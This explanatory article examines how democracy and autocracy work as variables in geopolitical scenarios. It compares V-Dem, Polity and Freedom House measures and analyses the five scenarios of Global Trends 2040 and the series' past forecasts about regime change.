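# Democracy and autocracy as variables in geopolitical foresight, and their use in AI scenarios

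## What is a regime-type variable?

Geopolitical foresight means working out how relations between states, and politics within them, could develop over the coming years or decades. Governments, companies and think tanks use it to prepare for several possible futures. In many of these futures, much depends on whether democracies or autocracies are more powerful. The best-known example of such foresight is Global Trends 2040, which the US National Intelligence Council published in 2021.

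In *The US is No Longer a Democracy. Will It Stay That Way?*, the political scientist Victor points out that "regime" can mean either the people who hold power or the kind of government they run. Foresight uses the second sense, so regime type means how a state is ruled, above all whether voters can remove their rulers in fair elections and whether courts, parliament and the press limit what those rulers do. A coup that replaces one general with another does not change the regime type. A regime-type variable is any element of a scenario or model that records whether states are democratic or autocratic, or are moving from one to the other. It may be a number in a data set or a line in a story ("by 2035 most of the region is back under military rule").

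### From drivers to stories

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, often with a probability attached. A scenario is a story about what could happen, and its author need not think it the most likely course of events. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a computer-science paper on automating scenario writing, takes its definition from two early futurists, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. They defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events constructed to draw attention to causes and moments of decision. The events must be possible and must not contradict one another. They should also bear on a decision the reader faces and challenge the reader's expectations. Scenarios in a set must differ in structure, not just make small changes to one base case.

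Scenario authors usually begin with a long list of drivers, the forces they expect to shape the future, such as ageing populations or energy prices. They often pick the two that seem most uncertain and give each two possible values. An uncertain driver whose values distinguish the scenarios in a set is called a scenario axis. Two axes with two values each give four combinations, and each combination is the basis for a story.

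Shell, the oil company, made the method well known in the early 1970s. Abdelwahed and colleagues use a simplified version of Shell's exercise, set in 1972, the year before the Arab-Israeli war. One axis is whether the oil producers' cartel acts together, and the other is whether the Middle East stays at peace. Shell's own scenarios dealt with oil supply and the revenues of producer states, not war.

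| | The region stays at peace | War breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| **The cartel holds together** | Present trends continue | An embargo hits the oil importers |
| **The cartel splits** | The economy keeps growing | War, but no lasting embargo |

A cell in this table is only an end point. To turn the embargo into a scenario, the author has to find a chain of events that leads there: war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel, still united, cuts off the United States. The steps also have to be consistent with each other. The embargo can't stay in force if the cartel breaks up halfway through, because a divided cartel can't enforce it.

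Two axes leave a great deal out. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wanted AI scenarios with more moving parts, so its team listed 25 parameters, kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question. Nine such questions allow 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. (Cross-impact analysis, which scores how far each driver's value favours or hinders the values of the others, makes this weeding more systematic.)

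We can check whether a set of scenarios included what later happened, although we can't mark a single scenario right or wrong as we would a forecast. Abdelwahed and colleagues tested their own program this way. They gave it the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, and it returned a set in which five of the 15 pairs of countries go to war. Three wars did break out among the six by the start of 2026, and all three were in the set. This is encouraging, but the paper appeared after the wars, and an analyst in 2021 would have had to choose the model's rules without knowing which wars would follow.

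### How researchers measure regime type

One of three widely used measures comes from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its main score, the Liberal Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the index combines an electoral component with a liberal one. The electoral component covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association. The liberal component covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and the checks that courts and the legislature place on the executive. Much of this rests on judgement. According to Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data*, even the fairness of an election is hard to define and assess, and experts can disagree about it. V-Dem therefore uses a statistical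 model to combine the experts' ratings into one estimate for each country and year, and publishes a margin of error.

The same data yield four classes:

- A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive.
- An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough fairness or freedom of speech and association.
- An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory levels of those freedoms.
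- A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and it protects civil liberties and equality before the law.

The line between electoral autocracy and electoral democracy determines whether a country counts as a democracy, and 21 countries are so close to it that they could belong on the other side. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies in 2025 but say the true number could be from 74 to 95. Other data sets draw the line elsewhere. Lührmann found in *Regimes of the World (RoW)* that the four-class scheme classified 7 to 12% of country-years differently from these data sets, and that it placed countries with manipulated elections among the autocracies more often than they did. To detect movement, V-Dem's researchers look for yearly changes of more than 0.01 in the electoral score that add up to more than 0.1 over several years.

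Polity, a project of the Center for Systemic Peace, scores states from −10 to 10. According to the Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual*, coders give each state a democracy score and an autocracy score, both from 0 to 10, and subtract the autocracy score from the democracy score. A state needs a final score of at least 6 to count as a democracy. It earns up to four democracy points for constraints on its chief executive, up to three for open political competition and up to three for how the executive takes office. Unlimited executive authority adds three autocracy points. The rating of executive constraints can therefore move the final score by seven of the scale's twenty points, more than any other component. Polity counts civil liberties as part of democracy but does not code them.

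Freedom House, an American non-profit, assesses the freedoms people have in practice. According to its *FAQ*, analysts award 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions, for a maximum of 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. The two totals count equally towards a country's status of Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Besides elections, the questions cover matters such as property rights, academic freedom and freedom of movement. Freedom House separately classes a country as an electoral democracy if it scores at least 7 points for the electoral process, 20 for political rights as a whole and 30 for civil liberties.

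These methods produce three different results for the United States in 2025. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) scores it 81 out of 100 and rates it Free. Nord and colleagues score it 0.57, down from 0.79 in 2023, and reclassify it from a liberal to an electoral democracy. The Center for Systemic Peace scores it 0 from 20 January 2025 and no longer considers it a democracy.

The three agree on more than these results suggest. All of them rate American elections as competitive and record a growth in the president's power, but they differ in how much that growth lowers the country's score. Polity's coders gave the presidency the lowest rating for constraints, "unlimited executive authority". The country gets three democracy points for competitive elections and one for factional politics, but it also gets three autocracy points for the presidency's rating and one for restricted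 participation. Subtracting the autocracy points from the democracy points gives a score of zero. The score in 2021 was 8, and most of the fall comes from the rating for constraints on the presidency.

V-Dem spreads the same development across several components. Its rating for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, and its rating for judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Election quality kept the total higher because V-Dem's experts reassess it only in election years, so the 2025 figure still reflects the 2024 election. Freedom House gave the country 2 points out of 4 on whether elected representatives determine policy, and full marks on whether the president and Congress won free and fair elections. A country can lose at most 4 points out of 100 on any single question in Freedom House's main list.

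Polity's verdict probably deserves the least weight. It is a website notice from a project whose released data end in 2018, and it dates the change to inauguration day, before nearly all of the conduct that V-Dem and Freedom House assessed. But better data would not settle the dispute, because it is partly about what democracy is. An author who describes the United States as a democracy at the start of a scenario is therefore choosing one measure over another, perhaps without realizing it.

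### State capacity and blocs

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, for example to collect taxes, enforce laws or move an army. It is separate from regime type. The Polity IV Project treats the growth of the state's power to regulate, tax and mobilise people as one historical process and the widening of political participation as another, and it leaves open how closely state control over society and the economy is linked to democracy or autocracy. V-Dem classes both the United Arab Emirates and Haiti as closed autocracies, although the Emirates have a tightly run administration and Haiti's government has lost much of the capital city to gangs. Readers who confuse capacity with regime type can misread Polity's data. The version of the score meant for comparisons over time gives a 0 to a country whose central authority has collapsed, so Lebanon in 1980, during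 its civil war, has the same score as the United States in 2025.

A bloc is a group of states that act together in trade, defence or diplomacy. Hungary and Türkiye both belong to NATO, and V-Dem classed both as electoral autocracies in 2025.

Scenario titles often conflate the three. In the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Scenarios for 2040*, which summarises the stories in Global Trends 2040, "Renaissance of Democracies" describes a resurgence of democracies led by the United States. The title refers to a regime type, the description adds the leader of a bloc, and a reader may well assume that the democracies also govern competently. Each of these can occur without the others. More states could become democratic while American alliances weaken, or an American-led bloc could prosper with several autocracies in it.

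### Four roles for regime type

Regime type can enter a scenario in four ways.

| Role | What regime type does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Axis | Its value tells the scenarios in a set apart | In two of the four scenarios most large states are democracies in 2040, and in the other two most are autocracies. |
| Cause | It brings about other events or makes them likelier | A free press reports an outbreak of disease early, and the government has to act before it spreads. |
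| Outcome | It follows from other events | A long recession discredits the elected government, and the army takes power. |
| Label | It names one side in a rivalry and does nothing else | "The democracies" and "the autocracies" compete for computer chips, and the story would run the same way if the author renamed them North and South. |

Regime type is exogenous when it is an axis, because the author sets its value from outside the story, and endogenous when it is an outcome, because other events in the story produce it. A cause can be either, and regime type may have several roles in one scenario. For example, if a recession leads to a coup and the military government then closes the borders, the coup is an outcome of the recession and military rule is a cause of the border closure.

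Causes and labels are hard to tell apart on a quick reading, because an author who writes "the democracies" usually has some causal idea in mind, even if they don't state it. A simple test is to swap the two sides' regimes and check whether any later event has to change. If none does, regime type was a label.

The role also affects how finely an author needs to measure regime type. Two broad classes are enough for most axes, but an outcome needs a finer measure, closer to V-Dem's index, because a country can become much less democratic without becoming an autocracy, as the United States did between 2023 and 2025.

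### Advanced AI and technology-agnostic scenarios

Advanced AI here means AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as skilled people. A scenario is technology-agnostic if its political logic would stay the same whatever AI could do.

This is a matter of degree. The oil scenarios of 1972 are at one end, since neither the war nor the embargo depends on what computers can do. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios are near the other end. Its team discarded every combination in which the United States and China enter an all-out AI race before AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, reasoning that governments would not treat AI as such an urgent national security matter without those gains. The central political conflict in these scenarios therefore depends on a technical threshold. None of their nine core parameters is regime type, though three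 mention China. Many political scenarios fall in between, with AI raising economic growth a little or making surveillance cheaper while elections, coups and alliances work much as before.

One can place a scenario on this range by imagining its AI first as much weaker and then as advanced, and counting the steps in the story that would have to change. For example, a story in which a dictator falls because soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd still works with weaker AI. If the AI is advanced, the dictator may no longer need the soldiers, so the ending may have to change.

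## How does Global Trends 2040 treat democracy and autocracy?

The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, published *Global Trends 2040* in 2021 as the seventh edition of a series that began in 1997. The Council writes each edition for policymakers drawing up a national security strategy early in a presidential term. According to its introduction, *Global Trends 2040* does not represent US policy or the collective view of the intelligence agencies.

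### How the Council built its scenarios

The analysis has three parts. The first covers four structural forces: demographics, the environment, economics and technology. The Council chose these because they affect almost every country and the data allow fairly confident projections. The second part, on "emerging dynamics", covers how people and leaders respond to those forces within societies, states and the international system. These responses are harder to predict because they depend on choices nobody has made yet. The third part consists of five scenarios for 2040.

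Democracy and autocracy belong to the second part, so the Council treats regime type mainly as endogenous. It is also more cautious about politics than about population. For each of nine regions, it projects median age and income per head to 2040, but it gives regime type only for 2020, as a count of countries in each of V-Dem's four classes.

The authors consulted widely, talking to high school students in Washington and civil society organisations in Africa, among others. According to the National Intelligence Council's *GT2040 Acknowledgements*, outside partners also ran simulations, scenario exercises and workshops on the main uncertainties. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, of which the Council is part, lists three questions that shaped the scenarios:

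- How severe will global challenges such as climate change and disease become?
- How will states and other actors, such as companies and campaign groups, engage with the world?
- What will states give priority to?

None of the three questions is about whether states are democracies or autocracies, so regime type is not an axis in Global Trends 2040, even though one scenario has "democracies" in its title. It is hard to identify any axes at all. Three questions with two answers each would give eight combinations, but the Council wrote five scenarios and did not publish the answers that define each one. It sorted the scenarios mainly by severity. In three of them, global challenges get worse gradually and the rivalry between the United States and China dominates. In Separate Silos and Tragedy and Mobilization, a severe shock makes that rivalry less central.

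### Which regimes does the Council expect to last?

The chapter on states in the National Intelligence Council's *Emerging Dynamics* begins with a gap between what people expect from governments and what governments deliver. Slow growth, public debt, ageing and climate damage limit what governments can do, while increasingly educated and connected citizens demand more. The Council expects the gap to widen in every region and under every kind of regime. In Latin America and the Caribbean, for example, surveys in 18 countries found that average satisfaction with how democracy was working fell from 59% in 2010 to 40% in 2018.

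The Council expects "adaptability and performance" to matter most in determining which regimes prosper. A government that provides security, raises living standards and holds a divided society together keeps its legitimacy, meaning people accept its right to rule. If it fails, it will face challengers, some of whom will want a different system. Democracies have some protection because people who dislike a government's results may still accept it as the winner of a fair election.

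This argument depends more on state capacity than on regime type. Neither type is bound to perform better, and the Council goes on to write one scenario in which democracies outperform China and another in which the reverse happens. The argument is also hard to test, because a regime that has survived a crisis will look adaptable afterwards, and the chapter offers no way to measure adaptability beforehand.

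A democracy can survive poor performance because voters can replace the government and keep the system. Where democracy has eroded, the Council blames distrust of established parties and anxiety about jobs, status and immigration, which have brought to power illiberal leaders who then weaken democratic institutions. In newer democracies, it gives more weight to weak state capacity, corruption, inequality and armies with a strong role in politics. China and Russia add outside pressure, for example by supplying technology for digital repression.

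The Council saw a high risk that democracy would keep eroding for at least another decade. It cited V-Dem's finding that in 2020, 34% of the world's people lived in countries where democracy was declining, compared with 4% in countries that were becoming more democratic. These are shares of population, so one country the size of India accounts for nearly 18 percentage points. The figures also don't measure how much democracy declined in each country.

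The chapter also reports that of 75 democracies that had declined substantially since 1994, 60 eventually became autocracies. This 80% rate covers only countries that had already declined substantially, so it is not the risk facing a typical democracy. It suggests that erosion seldom stops by itself once it has gone far. The Council also offers a more hopeful reading, in which the recent losses are a temporary setback in a century-long trend towards democracy.

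Global Trends 2040 is also pessimistic about autocracies. They face many of the same pressures as democracies and may adapt less well, so a regime can look stable for years and then fall suddenly and violently. One reason is corruption, which tends to be worse in autocracies and motivated many of the protests of the 2010s. Protests toppled ten authoritarian regimes between 2010 and 2017, and another 19 lost power in elections, often called in response to mass protests. Many autocracies also depend on oil or other commodities. A ruler who buys loyalty with oil money has less to hand out when the price falls, and a shift to clean energy could keep oil prices low.

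The Council was most worried about personalist regimes, in which one person or a small group holds power. These tend to be the most corrupt and erratic, the least likely to plan for succession and the most likely to start wars. Their share of dictatorships rose from 23% in 1988 to 40% in 2016, and the Council saw China and Saudi Arabia moving in the same direction. Part of this rise may reflect the collapse of other dictatorships, such as the one-party states of Eastern Europe, which would increase the personalist share even without any new personalist regimes.

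Autocracies have advantages too. Centralised power lets some of them respond quickly to new problems, and cheap digital surveillance has made them more durable. But their opponents can use digital technology to organise, and autocracies have historically innovated less because they misallocate resources. The Council doesn't estimate which of these effects will be stronger, and its scenarios differ on this.

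### Regime type in the five scenarios

Although regime type is not an axis, it plays some part in every scenario.

| Scenario | Main role | What regime type does |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | Cause, then outcome | Open systems innovate faster, and other countries then copy them |
| A World Adrift | Cause | Democracies are deadlocked, while central control helps China adapt |
| Competitive Coexistence | Label | It names two rivals that trade with each other and keep their own systems |
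| Separate Silos | Outcome | Governments under strain mix democratic and authoritarian methods |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | Outcome, and a minor cause | Famine brings down regimes, and democracies and China reach the same climate policy by different routes |

Renaissance of Democracies has the clearest causal chain. As the Office of the Director of National Intelligence tells it, the democracies' side of the story goes like this:

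1. The success of the COVID-19 vaccines in 2020–21 draws attention to the value of research.
2. Governments, companies and research institutes in the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, share information and coordinate their work on AI, biotechnology and other fields.
3. Over the next ten years they make a series of breakthroughs, which raise productivity and set off an economic boom.
4. Growth and new technology increase state capacity, so democratic governments provide better services and security.
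5. These governments use their new resources to fight corruption and become more transparent. Public trust recovers, societies become less divided, and disinformation loses much of its force.
6. By the mid-2030s the United States and its allies lead the world in AI, robotics and several other technologies. Developing countries conclude that democracies cope better with global problems, and Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria fully embrace democracy.

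China and Russia move in the opposite direction. China completes its crackdown on Hong Kong in 2022 and spends the next decade tightening repression. Leading scientists and entrepreneurs from both countries seek asylum in the United States and Europe, and innovation at home dwindles. By 2029 China is stuck in the middle-income trap, where growth stalls before a country becomes rich. Russia declines as its workforce stagnates and its elites fight each other after Putin. Both countries threaten their neighbours but avoid direct violence because of its consequences.

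Regime type is a cause here. If we swap the two sides' regimes, the second step fails, because closed governments would have to share their research freely, and the scientists would flee in the other direction. The third and fourth steps depend much less on regime type, since an autocracy that made the same discoveries could also grow rich and improve its services.

The last step, from admiration to imitation, is the weakest. Leaders who admire another country's results may still not want courts and a free press to limit their own power, and the Council doesn't explain why they would give way. All four of the countries it names already held multiparty elections in 2021, so the change would be more a deepening of democracy than a series of revolutions. The scenario also gives too many causes for the decline of China and Russia to isolate the effect of repression. China, for example, also suffers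 from an ageing population and heavy debt, which would slow a democracy too.

Within days of the report's publication, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, questioned the link between freedom and innovation. In *A Resurgence of Democracy in 2040?*, Aftergood (2021) wrote that the scenario contains many assumptions that the Council neither states nor defends. One is that the United States would welcome the fleeing scientists, although its immigration rules were making it hard for foreign AI specialists to stay after their studies. He also pointed to Russia, which was developing a wide range of military robots despite its suppression of dissent. The Russian example shows that any general tendency for repression to slow innovation has exceptions in technology that matters to a military rivalry. One counterexample doesn't refute the tendency, however,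 and researchers still dispute how strong the effect is.

A World Adrift reverses the causal argument. The vaccine rollout is slow and inefficient, and many economies never fully recover. Debt, ageing and repeated climate disasters use up money that might have gone to education and research. Voters become more polarised, opposition movements can't agree on what they want, and policy swings wildly. This paralysis occurs mainly in democracies. China has many of the same problems but copes better, which Global Trends 2040 attributes to stronger social cohesion and trust, quick central direction, a record of delivering jobs and services, and a political system that represses competing voices. China becomes the world's largest economy by 2030, and by 2035 it has forced Taiwan into talks on unification.

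Only the central direction and the repression are features of autocracy. A well-run democracy could also have cohesion and a record of delivery, so part of autocracy's apparent advantage comes from state capacity. The two scenarios don't contradict each other, since autocracies might be better at handling emergencies and worse at research. However, the Council never says under what conditions one effect would outweigh the other. Which one prevails in each scenario depends in large part on whether the Council opens it with a successful vaccine campaign or a failed one.

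In the Global Trends 2040 scenarios, other countries copy the democracies' system when democracies succeed, but hardly any copy China's when China does. Many governments accept Chinese investment and surveillance equipment, yet few want to live under a Chinese-led order. The chapter on states mentions both a possible revival of democracy and a possible "authoritarian wave", inspired partly by China's combination of capitalism, technology and political control, but only the revival became a scenario.

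### Separate Silos

In the Separate Silos scenario, governments become more authoritarian because the world economy breaks up. By the early 2030s, decades of job losses, trade disputes, and health and terrorist threats from abroad have led states to raise barriers. They restrict trade to conserve resources and protect domestic industries, although many economists had thought the major economies too intertwined to separate. Countries with large domestic markets or large neighbours adjust. Many developing countries lose export markets and sources of imports, and some come close to collapse. Their people try to migrate to richer countries, most of which turn them away.

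The internet closes as well. As physical barriers go up, people rely more on digital trade and communication, and repeated data breaches give governments a reason to control both. China and Iran strengthen their existing barriers. Then states that used to argue for an open internet build closed networks, partly to keep out unwanted ideas. By 2040, only the United States and a few close allies have anything like an open internet.

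Smaller states seek protection in blocs led by the United States, China, the European Union, Russia and India. The blocs aren't divided by regime type, since the United States and the European Union lead separate ones. Advances in AI, energy technology and 3D printing help make the blocs economically viable, but consumer prices rise steeply. Threatened states look for new protectors or build nuclear weapons, and small conflicts break out at the edges of the blocs.

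In this Global Trends 2040 scenario, states adopt "mixed political models" that combine elements of democracy and authoritarianism to keep order at home. They increase surveillance and may turn to repression, and many use an exclusionary nationalism to unite the majority against foreign enemies. The reasoning seems to be that separation makes people poorer and less secure, their discontent threatens the government, and the government responds with more control. The closed networks presumably make that control easier.

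But the Council gives little detail about the politics of this scenario. It mentions the mixed models only in the list of takeaways after the narrative, and it names no country that adopts one. It also doesn't say which democratic elements survive, so we can't tell whether V-Dem would still class such a country as a democracy.

Separate Silos also complicates the link between democracy and innovation. Innovation declines, even in democracies, because countries can't attract foreign talent or keep up international collaboration. Global Trends 2040 credits open political systems with the breakthroughs in Renaissance of Democracies, but those systems also had open borders and shared their research. Political openness and openness to other countries often go together, but a democracy can vote to close its borders.

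### Competitive Coexistence and Tragedy and Mobilization

In the Competitive Coexistence scenario, the United States and China conclude after a period of weak growth that they need each other's trade. In the 2030s they agree to protect their most important common economic interests, but still compete for technology and influence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes two rival "communities of common values", one built on state direction, autocratic control and surveillance, and the other on private enterprise, democracy and personal freedom.

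In these descriptions, regime type mostly identifies the rivals and has little effect on events. Trade makes war less attractive, large companies manage much of the flow of goods and information, and people on each side rally behind their own government. All of this could happen between two democracies. The rivals compete over models of government, but the Council describes no country that changes its regime as a result.

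The chapter on international relations in the National Intelligence Council's *Emerging Dynamics* predicts sharper competition over models of government, but with less ideological intensity than in the Cold War. The Chinese Communist Party seeks acceptance of its monopoly on power, while Russia promotes traditional values and wants to dominate much of Eurasia. Both countries tend to avoid formal alliances. The autocracies are therefore not a bloc in the way that NATO is, which helps explain why the dividing line between democracies and autocracies is unclear.

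Tragedy and Mobilization begins with a global famine in the early 2030s, after ocean warming ruins fisheries and changing rainfall cuts harvests. Unrest brings down leaders and regimes, but the Council doesn't say whether the fallen regimes are democratic or what replaces them. A youth movement demands radical environmental reform. Green parties sweep elections in several European countries between 2034 and 2036, and the European Union starts a campaign for much more international aid. China, also hit badly by the famine, supports the campaign in the hope of calming unrest in its cities.

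European governments act because voters elected Greens, and the Chinese Communist Party acts because it fears unrest and can present the policy as a patriotic mission. Global Trends 2040 describes the result as a partnership between progressive European parties and the Chinese Communist Party. Regime type affects each side's reasons for acting, but both end up cooperating. A new international body, the Human Security Council, admits states and non-state groups, democratic or not, if they take verifiable action on food, health and the environment. The countries that resist are mainly energy exporters such as Russia and some Gulf states. They are autocracies, but the report attributes their resistance to their dependence on fossil fuels.

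### AI as a mainstream technology

The National Intelligence Council's *Structural Forces* defines AI to include artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that may match or exceed a human's capacity to understand and learn. The full report illustrates this with a timeline extending to 2060, which shows narrow systems such as autopilots, spam filters and facial recognition, followed by a note that AGI's "emergence and capability are unclear".

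AGI plays no further part in the argument. The section on AI, "Artificial Intelligence Becoming Mainstream", appears alongside sections on new materials and biotechnology. The Council expects AI to improve healthcare, transport, teaching, everyday software and crop yields by 2040. It will eliminate some jobs and create others, with people and machines often working together, so governments and companies will have to retrain workers. Armed forces that adopt AI will gain strong advantages in weapons, defences and cyber operations. They may also have less time to decide in a crisis, which increases the pressure to automate decisions and the risk that a war escalates by accident.

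Global Trends 2040 links AI to regime type mainly through surveillance. The Council expects authoritarian governments to use the growing supply of data to monitor and even control their people. AI can also help governments direct services and reduce crime. AI surveillance is not confined to autocracies. At least 74 countries had adopted it by 2018, and both Chinese and Western companies supplied it. The Council says China wants to export surveillance systems to support friendly governments and gain leverage over them. In elections and public debate, AI could help propagandists tailor messages to their audiences and adjust them almost in real time.

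The Council is undecided about which kind of system will lead in AI. State-led economies may find it easier to concentrate money and data, while open economies have more creativity and competition. In the Renaissance of Democracies scenario, the open economies lead, but the Council gives no further evidence for this outcome.

Only two of the five scenarios mention AI by name. In Renaissance of Democracies it is one of several fields in which democracies make breakthroughs, and in Separate Silos it is one of three technologies that keep the blocs viable. Both plots would still work if AI had stopped improving in 2021, because biotechnology and energy storage could have produced the boom and 3D printing could have helped the blocs make their own goods. The scenarios are therefore close to the technology-agnostic end of the range. AI as the Council defined it could have upset its political assumptions,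 for example by making the emigration of scientists less damaging to China, but the Council didn't explore that possibility in any scenario.

### Reactions in 2021

Many reviewers commented first on the report's tone. Gale (2021), in *The NIC’s Global Trends 2040 Report*, found the outlook bleaker and more turbulent than before. In World Politics Review's *The U.S. Intelligence Community’s Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures*, the columnist Stewart Patrick thought this edition acknowledged more explicitly than any earlier one that no single country would dominate the world. He found the Council most convincing on the four structural trends, which don't include regime type.

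A second article, World Politics Review's *The U.S. Intelligence Community Looks Ahead With Anxiety*, went further and said that even the Renaissance of Democracies and Competitive Coexistence scenarios assume the ascendancy of China and Russia. This is a poor description of Renaissance of Democracies, in which China stagnates and Russia declines.

The US Institute of Peace (USIP) discussed the report with its lead author, Maria Langan-Riekhof, and a panel that included Carter Ham, a retired general. According to USIP, Ham thought the best outcome would be the least likely unless governments took concrete steps towards it. The report offers few such steps. Rogers, in *US security analysts tackle shape-shifting threats with more of the same*, valued much of the analysis but complained that it went only halfway, since preventing the conflicts it describes would require early economic and climate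 action. The Council doesn't advocate policies, so it had ruled out recommending such action from the start.

Gregory Treverton, who had chaired the Council during the Obama administration, knew the method better than the other reviewers. In *Global Trends*, Treverton (2021) expected something close to Competitive Coexistence, but with two loose clubs whose members hedge and come and go. That would weaken the label further, because a country could belong to the American club without being a democracy. He also thought that the report, like earlier editions, in practice looked only five to ten years ahead, and that it should have examined "wild cards", unlikely events with large consequences. His examples included China remaining in the middle-income trap, the sudden collapse of Russia or Saudi Arabia, and the breakup of the United States.

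The first of these is already in Renaissance of Democracies, where China is stuck by 2029. The American example points to a larger gap, since none of the five scenarios describes the United States breaking up or ceasing to be a democracy, although the chapter on states warns that democracy is eroding even in wealthy, established democracies.

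## How well did the Global Trends series foresee changes of regime?

The Council published six editions before Global Trends 2040, and the target years of the first four have passed. The boldest claim about a regime in the 1997 edition, which looked ahead to 2010, was that North Korea would be transformed within 15 years, ending military tension on the peninsula. The edition also predicted that Russia's central government would not easily regain the authority it had lost. The Washington Times (2012) listed both among the series' failures. The Kim family still rules North Korea, and Vladimir Putin restored central control over Russia in the 2000s while making the country more autocratic.

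In 2000 the Council expected economic and social pressures to challenge the legitimacy of China's regime by 2015, and perhaps its survival. The Communist Party was firmly in power in 2015. Treverton, who was chairing the Council by then, compared the old edition with events. In *Lessons in Thinking about the Future* (2021), he judged that the Council had done "pretty well" overall but had relied too much on straight-line projection. Globalisation looked healthy in the late 1990s, and the Council assumed it would stay that way.

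The Council's best forecast about democracy came in 2004, when it wrote that the "third wave" of democratisation, which began in Portugal in 1974, might be partly reversed by 2020, particularly in the former Soviet Union and Southeast Asia. This went against the mood of the time, when the US president was promoting democracy abroad and crowds in Ukraine were overturning a rigged election. Nord and colleagues now estimate that the level of democracy experienced by the average person peaked in 2003, and they class Russia, Belarus, Thailand, the Philippines and Myanmar as autocracies. The same edition was less accurate about the Middle East, where the Council thought pluralism could gain ground in key countries. The region is still the least democratic in the world. Tunisia, the only country where the 2011 uprisings produced a democracy that lasted several years, is an autocracy again.

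In the 2008 edition, the National Intelligence Council thought backsliding more likely than another wave of democratisation, although it stayed optimistic about the long run. In 2017, under Gregory Treverton, it warned that populism on the left and right would threaten liberalism, and that democracy "can no longer be taken for granted".

Before the 2012 edition, the Council commissioned an academic review of the first four editions. The reviewers found that the series had been right about the direction of change ("China up, Russia down") but had underestimated its speed. These directions concern national power, which can rise or decline without a change in regime type, as it did in both countries for most of the period.

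### China and the income threshold

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) was the edition most hopeful about democracy. It placed about 50 countries in an awkward stage between autocracy and democracy. The Council expected rising incomes and ageing populations to help democracy advance, though with many reversals. It said other countries had a "democratic deficit", meaning that their economic and social development was ahead of their system of government. China and the Gulf states made up much of this group.

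The Council wrote that China would pass an income of $15,000 per head within five years, adjusted for price differences between countries, and that reaching this level often triggers democratisation. It added that a democratic China could set off an immense wave of change in other authoritarian states. The Council stopped short of predicting that China would democratise, and it also listed a democratic China among its "black swans", events that would cause large-scale disruption if they happened.

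The theory behind the threshold goes back to the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, who observed in 1959 that richer countries were more likely to be democracies. Growth creates an educated middle class, gives people a living that does not depend on the state, and makes losing an election less of a disaster. The pattern could arise if dictatorships turn into democracies as they grow rich. But it could also arise if countries become democratic at any level of income, for all sorts of reasons, and only the rich ones stay democratic.

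Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi tried to separate these explanations in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), using data for 1950 to 1990. They found that wealth greatly helped democracies survive but did little to bring them about. No democracy in their data had fallen at an income above Argentina's in 1975, which was $6,055 in 1985 prices. That is very roughly $13,000 in 2012 prices, not far from the Council's figure, but it is the level above which existing democracies seemed safe and does not show when dictatorships fall. Carles Boix and Susan Stokes disputed the result in 2003. Using data going back to the nineteenth century, they found that growth also made transitions to democracy more likely. Even by their account, this is a tendency across many countries, and no particular income sets off the change.

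China's income per person passed $15,000 in the late 2010s, and in 2018 the country abolished the limit on presidential terms. Nord and colleagues put it among the lowest-scoring countries in the world in 2025, and Freedom House gives it 9 points out of 100. The Gulf monarchies also remain among the most autocratic states, but they were always a poor test of the theory, because a ruler with oil revenue can become rich without the social changes that Lipset described. Hungary counts against the theory's other claim, that democracies survive in rich countries, because it became an electoral autocracy at an income far above Argentina's in 1975.

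One surviving dictatorship can't refute a claim about tendencies, and China may yet democratise. But 71% of the countries that Freedom House rated Not Free in 2005 were still Not Free twenty years later, so "no change" would have been a sensible starting forecast for China at any income. The Council gave no reason to think that the income threshold would give a better forecast.

The Council published its most optimistic edition in 2012. Nord and colleagues find that the average country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index peaked that year, at 0.41, and has since fallen by 10%.

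### What can be scored

We can grade a forecast if it comes with a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a coup an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A single score means little, but the average over a few hundred forecasts shows who is more accurate. With that many forecasts, we can also check whether the events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time.

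A scenario has no probability to put into this formula. It is also a chain of events, and long chains are improbable. Renaissance of Democracies has about six steps. If each had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario would have about a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of coming true. We therefore learn little about its quality if it doesn't.

Apparent successes are just as hard to interpret. Burrows (2021), in *Reading between the lines of the US intelligence community’s latest reports*, counts a scenario from the 2004 edition as a "home run" because it described a new caliphate a decade before Islamic State declared one. Burrows was the principal author of that edition, so he is judging his own work. The edition also contained three other scenarios, and the Council never said how likely any of them was.

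We can, however, score claims within a scenario or the surrounding analysis if they have a date, an observable outcome and an agreed measure. The claim that China would pass $15,000 within five years qualifies. The statement that pluralism "could" gain ground in the Middle East doesn't. Strictly speaking, neither does the Council's successful warning about the third wave, because the Council said only what might happen. A conditional claim can be checked only if its condition is met.

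Researchers can partly overcome vague wording by having readers estimate the probability it implies, then scoring those estimates. *Analysis reports vs. prediction market* (2018) describes studies in which analysts made such estimates from forecasts written in ordinary prose. The scores depend partly on the reader, though, since two people may assign very different probabilities to a phrase such as "we cannot rule out".

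### Global Trends 2040 after five years

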